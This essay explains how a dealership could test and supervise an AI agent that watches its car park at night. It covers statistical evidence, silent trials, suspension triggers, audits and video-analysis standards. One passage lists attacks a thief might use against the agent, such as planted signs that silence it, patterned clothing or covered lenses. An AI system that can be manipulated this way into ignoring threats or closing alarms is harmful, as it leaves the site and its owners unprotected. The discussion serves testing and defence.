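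A good agent can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no misses in 60 trials. An agent that misses 2 percent of threats has only a 30 percent chance of passing. Allowing two misses in 124 trials raises that chance to 55 percent. A buyer can also ask for more confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for medical trials with no adverse events. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the dispatch test needs 46,000 clean events.

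The owner must also define what counts as an event. If the dealership's cameras record 10,000 events a day, counting every car and cat, the test's 30,000 clean events take three days. But the target of one wrongful dispatch per 10,000 events would then allow almost one wrongful dispatch a day. If the owner counts only people on the lot after closing, and there are 20 a night, the target allows one every 500 nights, and the test takes more than four years.

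It may be clearer to set the limit in years. Showing that a site will have fewer than one wrongful dispatch in ten years takes about 30 years of operation without one. A seller with 100 similar sites could accumulate that record in less than four months, if every site ran the same version with the same settings. Even then, a good average could hide one bad site. Medicine has the same problem. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the researcher Melissa McCradden warns that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

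### Why repeated footage counts for less

The rule of 3/n assumes that one trial's result doesn't help to predict the next. Video can easily violate that assumption. A camera produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but if the lot is empty throughout, those frames are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Separate events from one night can be nearly as repetitive if they all involve the same cat.

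Staged threats can repeat themselves too. Suppose six actors each walk past the same camera ten times. If the agent recognises an actor on the first walk, it will probably do so again, because the height, clothes, angle and lighting are the same. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With n = 60, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the result is about 11. Eleven clean trials can't rule out a miss rate of 24 percent, so the dealership would be wrong to claim less than 5.

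*The silent trial*, a medical study of a tool for reading kidney ultrasounds, gives an example of the problem. The researchers treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent samples. They were concerned that this discarded information about changes between scans, but it can also make a sample seem larger than it is.

Varying the trial conditions helps, but it leaves fewer trials for each condition. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the 3/n rule to subgroups such as age bands. If only ten of the 60 staged threats took place in rain and the agent caught all ten, its miss rate in rain could still be as high as 26 percent. The dealership could run more trials in rain or have a person watch the cameras when it rains.

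### Recorded video, staged threats and attacks

The cheapest tests use recorded video from the site. Someone labels several weeks of ordinary footage, and the agent processes it with the loudspeaker disconnected. The installer can use part of the footage to choose thresholds and improve the wording of rules, but should keep the rest for a final test. Otherwise, the agent may do well only because the installer tuned it to that footage.

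Testing the agent on recordings shows how it treats cleaners, foxes and late customers, but the recordings probably contain few thieves. They also can't show how people react to the agent's voice. A man who hears "Do you need help finding your car?" may wave at the camera, run away or walk toward the loudspeaker, and the agent's next decision depends on what he does.

Staged threats can make up for a lack of real thieves during testing. For the car park, actors should try door handles at different distances, in different clothes and weather, on every camera that the claim covers. Other actors should do similar-looking but harmless things, such as searching for a car, wiping a windscreen, or holding a phone at arm's length. The seller's staff shouldn't score the results, and the agent's operators shouldn't know which nights include a test. The person running the trial must disconnect any automatic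 police request and tell the local police in advance, since officers could otherwise be sent to confront an actor carrying a crowbar.

The dealership then needs to try the attacks a thief might use, including planted signs, patterned clothing, a covered lens and a man with a clipboard. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that hospitals document similar stress tests, with deliberately difficult images, before an AI system can affect patients.

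The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. If a printed sign works once in 100 attempts with different wording, a thief who finds that wording can use it every night. Any successful attack should therefore lead to a fix or a narrower permission, however rare it was in testing. A sign that silences an agent that can only speak leaves the site with its older alarms, but if the agent can close alarms, the same sign might remove those too.

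### The silent trial

In a silent trial, or shadow trial, the agent receives live data and chooses actions, but its software doesn't carry them out. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for AI that analyses tissue samples. The researchers freeze the system, run it on new patients in the hospital where it is meant to work, and hide its predictions from the doctors. This can expose faults that don't appear with stored data, such as missing records, failed jobs, and results that arrive too late to use.

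At the dealership, the software would log "play warning 2, loudspeaker 3" without playing it. Operators would keep handling alarms from the old alarm chain. The trial would show how often the agent would have played a warning, whether the badge and locker records arrived in time, and how long each decision took. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using this stage to estimate how many alerts staff will receive. The dealership could use that estimate to check whether it has enough reviewers.

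Operators need to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A hospital in Singapore did this when it tested a chatbot that advises staff on preparing patients for surgery. According to *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, then asked the chatbot and compared its answer with their own. If they had seen the answer first, any agreement might have come from automation bias.

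Even when the agent and the operators agree, both could have misread the same dark picture. A supervisor should check the video and find out what happened, for example by looking for damaged cars in the morning and asking customers who collected vehicles. Medical trials often leave out this check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that nearly all reported technical scores such as AUC, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. It also found no formal guidelines for running such trials.

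A security trial also has to deal with emergencies. If the agent recognises someone collapsing at 2 a.m., the alert shouldn't stay hidden to protect the experiment. One answer is to send alerts about possible threats to life to a reviewer outside the normal monitoring team. The dealership can then help the person and analyse those events separately.

Eight wrong choices in 60 nights may be enough evidence to start playing warnings, but a silent trial can't show whether the warnings frighten innocent people, deter thieves or make operators less attentive. Campanella and colleagues state that their software doesn't establish that a model is safe or effective. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that success in silent use doesn't by itself justify activating a medical system. Results from a silent trial can still contribute to the assurance argument. *Systematic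 prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial that used such results to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case.

### Limited autonomy and the conditions for ending it

In the first live stage, the agent should have only the permission that the argument supports, which is to play approved warnings in the customer car park at night. For the first month, a person might review every warning the next morning. After that, reviewing a sample may be enough, as long as someone also looks into every complaint.

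The owner should write down the conditions for withdrawing the permission before the agent starts. Once everyone depends on it, they will find it easier to explain away a bad week. *Clinical Harness* recommends this kind of trigger for medical systems and lists repeated overrides by staff, safety events and version changes among the things to monitor. For the car park, the conditions might be:

| What happens | What the dealership does |
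|---|---|
| The agent speaks outside the permitted hours or area | Switches off its speech immediately |
| It gives four or more wrong warnings in a week | Suspends speech until someone finds the cause |
| It misses a staged intruder | Has a person watch that area, and repeats the tests there |
| Nobody has reviewed last week's warnings | Suspends speech until the review is complete |

These limits also need to allow for chance. If the agent's long-run rate is eight wrong warnings in 60 nights, suspending it at four wrong warnings in a week would mean a suspension about once every 15 months by chance alone. With a limit of two, it would be suspended about one week in four, and the owner would soon start ignoring the rule.

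The monitoring centre should be able to switch off the agent's speech without asking the seller, and should practise doing so. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for monitoring and retiring AI models, but few studies of how organisations do it in practice.

A good record with warnings doesn't justify letting the agent call the police. The agent could draft the request and attach the picture, while a reviewer decides whether to send it. This would save the reviewer time and provide evidence of how often the agent's requests are wrong. Removing the reviewer would need a separate justification, and a single dealership might collect evidence too slowly to ever have one.

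### Checking the alarms the agent closed

If the dealership later lets the agent close alarms, someone needs to review the ones it closed. Otherwise, an owner who finds a broken window may never connect it with an alarm from three nights earlier.

A simple random sample is fair but is a slow way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the agent closes 900 alarms a month, including one real break-in. A reviewer who checks 160 at random has an 18 percent chance of finding it. Even 300 checks that found no mistakes would show only that the rate of wrong closures is probably below 1 percent, and 1 percent of 900 alarms is nine break-ins a month.

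The reviewer can do better by checking a larger share of the riskiest alarms. Suppose 60 of the 900 involve a person on the lot after closing, and there is an 80 percent chance that a wrong closure falls in that group. If the reviewer checks all 60 and a random 100 of the other 840, the chance of finding the break-in rises to 82 percent for the same amount of work. The random 100 are still needed because the agent may have wrongly recorded that nobody was there. One wrong closure among the 100 suggests about eight among the 840, so it adds more to the estimated total than one found among the 60.

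The reviewer should start with the original video and sensor signals, not the agent's summary. Supervisors can add a few staged break-ins to the sample to check whether the reviewer finds them.

An audit of closed alarms can't find a thief who never triggered an alarm. The dealership could look for misses by having someone watch random stretches of unflagged video, but this is slow. If a thief comes once every 100 nights, a person who watches one hour of each seven-hour night will see one about every 700 nights. Unannounced staged intrusions each month give the owner evidence much sooner about whether the agent misses intruders. Reports from neighbours, police and the morning staff also help, because they don't depend on what the agent detected.

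### When a model, prompt or camera changes

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested and the setting it was tested in. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking a medical model before its silent trial. Campanella and colleagues' software includes the model's version in each job's identifier, so running a new version on an old image counts as a new job. A security agent's log could also include the prompt, the threshold and each camera's position in the identifier.

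| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detector or VLM | Any judgement, including the model's stated confidence | Every test, including a silent trial |
| Edited prompt or response protocol | The rule may select different people, or conflict with another rule | Recorded video, look-alikes, planted signs, and a short silent trial |
| Moved or replaced camera | People may look smaller or pass through a blind spot | Staged threats in every area that the camera covers |
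| New lights, fence or building | Shadows and routes through the site may change | Staged threats at night |
| Replaced badge or locker system | The agent may treat missing data as "no activity" | Disconnection tests |

Frequent updates can make proper testing impossible. If a seller changes the model every month and the site needs a 60-night silent trial, each version will be replaced before its trial ends. The purchase contract should let the dealership stay on a tested version while the new one runs silently beside it on the same video. Reviewers can then focus on the events where the two versions chose different actions, plus a sample where they agreed, since both may be wrong.

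This arrangement is harder if the agent uses a model that another company hosts and can change or retire. Urgent security fixes also can't always wait 60 nights. In both cases, the dealership can keep the agent running but take away its permission to act until the tests are complete.

### What happens when the agent is unsure or cut off

What the agent should do when unsure depends on the action it is considering. If it isn't confident enough to give a warning, it can stay silent and send the clip to a person. If it isn't confident enough to close an alarm, it should leave the alarm open. A rule to "do nothing" when unsure would get both cases right, but it would also stop the agent from reporting a possible fire.

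Passing every doubtful event to a person works only if somebody has time to look. In Ortiz's test of questions about video, the program had to withhold more than a third of the answers to keep errors low. If an agent passed on a similar share of events on a busy night, its reviewers could face a long queue while a thief was on the lot. The silent trial should therefore measure the longest queue as well as the average one.

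The monitoring centre needs to know immediately if its connection to the agent breaks. The agent can send the centre a short message every minute, and the centre's software can raise an alarm if two in a row fail to arrive. The centre shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own failure, because a crashed program can't send anything. One internet failure may cut off the cameras, the agent and the reviewers together, so the site needs another route for its basic alarms, such as a mobile connection.

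The dealership can test all this by unplugging a camera at two in the morning, blocking the locker records, or stopping the VLM from responding, then measuring how long it takes a person to find out. The test fails if the screen at the monitoring centre shows a quiet car park, or if the older alarm system takes over as planned but nobody is on duty to answer it.

### Standards for video analysis and AI risk

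Buyers of video analysis software long had no standard way to compare products, as IFSEC Global reported when work on a standard began. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has now published one, IEC 62676-6. It is a new Part 6 of *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) and covers testing and grading software that analyses video in real time.

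The standard separates core capabilities, such as classifying objects, from complex ones, such as detecting loitering, tailgating or a person on the ground. It also grades the difficulty of the conditions, including night, poor light, camera shake and partly hidden people. It includes tests for abnormal video and for the device's ability to check itself, which are directly relevant to covered lenses and failed equipment. An annex describes how laboratories can test cameras with built-in analysis by pointing them at a screen that plays test footage.

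The dealership would learn much more from a grade under this standard than from an advertised accuracy figure. But the listed tests cover only what the software detects and reports, not whether it should speak to a person, close an alarm or ask for police. The dealership would still need trials with its own cameras, partly because a laboratory screen can't reproduce the far end of its lot in the rain.

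The IEC published Part 6 on 18 February 2026, so many products on sale may not have a grade yet. The IEC doesn't certify products itself, so a buyer should ask which independent laboratory did the tests. SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the Slovenian edition, gives April 2027 as the deadline for European countries to adopt the standard. Adoption doesn't oblige a dealership to buy only graded products.

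The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is broader and voluntary, and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it would test the agent in conditions like those at the site and make someone responsible for switching it off if it misbehaves. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents that advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and to decide where a person must approve its actions. Both frameworks are useful for planning, but neither sets a maximum rate of wrongful requests for police, so the owner still has to choose and justify one.

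### Independent tests of security products

Some independent tests of these companies' products exist, but the public can't read the most relevant ones. National Safe Skies Alliance, a non-profit funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tests security equipment at airports. Its *Report List* (2025) includes tests of Hakimo in 2022 and Ambient.ai in 2023, both in San Diego, and of a perimeter system from Evolon and Betacom in Charlotte in 2023.

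The Hakimo test took place more than two years before AI Operator went on sale and covered software that analyses video from doors with access control. Hakimo (2022) announced that the product had "completed" the evaluation, which doesn't show how well it performed. Only qualified airport staff can get the report. A dealership could ask Hakimo to describe the results, but they would be weak evidence of how a newer agent performs on an open lot. No independent test of AI Operator appears to be public.

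France has published a much more open evaluation, though it covers detectors that alert staff rather than agents that act. A 2023 law allowed a trial of video analysis at large public events, including the Paris Olympics. The Paris police, the city of Cannes and two transport operators, SNCF and RATP, took part, mostly using software from Wintics. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

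Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that performance depended heavily on what the software was looking for. It was broadly satisfactory for intrusions, movement through an area and crowd density, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very unsatisfactory for fires and people lying on the ground after a fall. Hakimo's chief executive has said that AI Operator detected a person who collapsed, and a newer system may well be better at detecting falls, but the French results are a good reason to test that ability separately.

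The committee also found that results differed between setup and real use, and it had trouble measuring missed events. The software's alerts led to few interventions. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, concluded that the results were too limited and incomplete to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, even though the trial had official funding, four experienced operators and an independent committee. A dealership that wants firmer answers about its own car park will have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent may speak there after 10 p.m.
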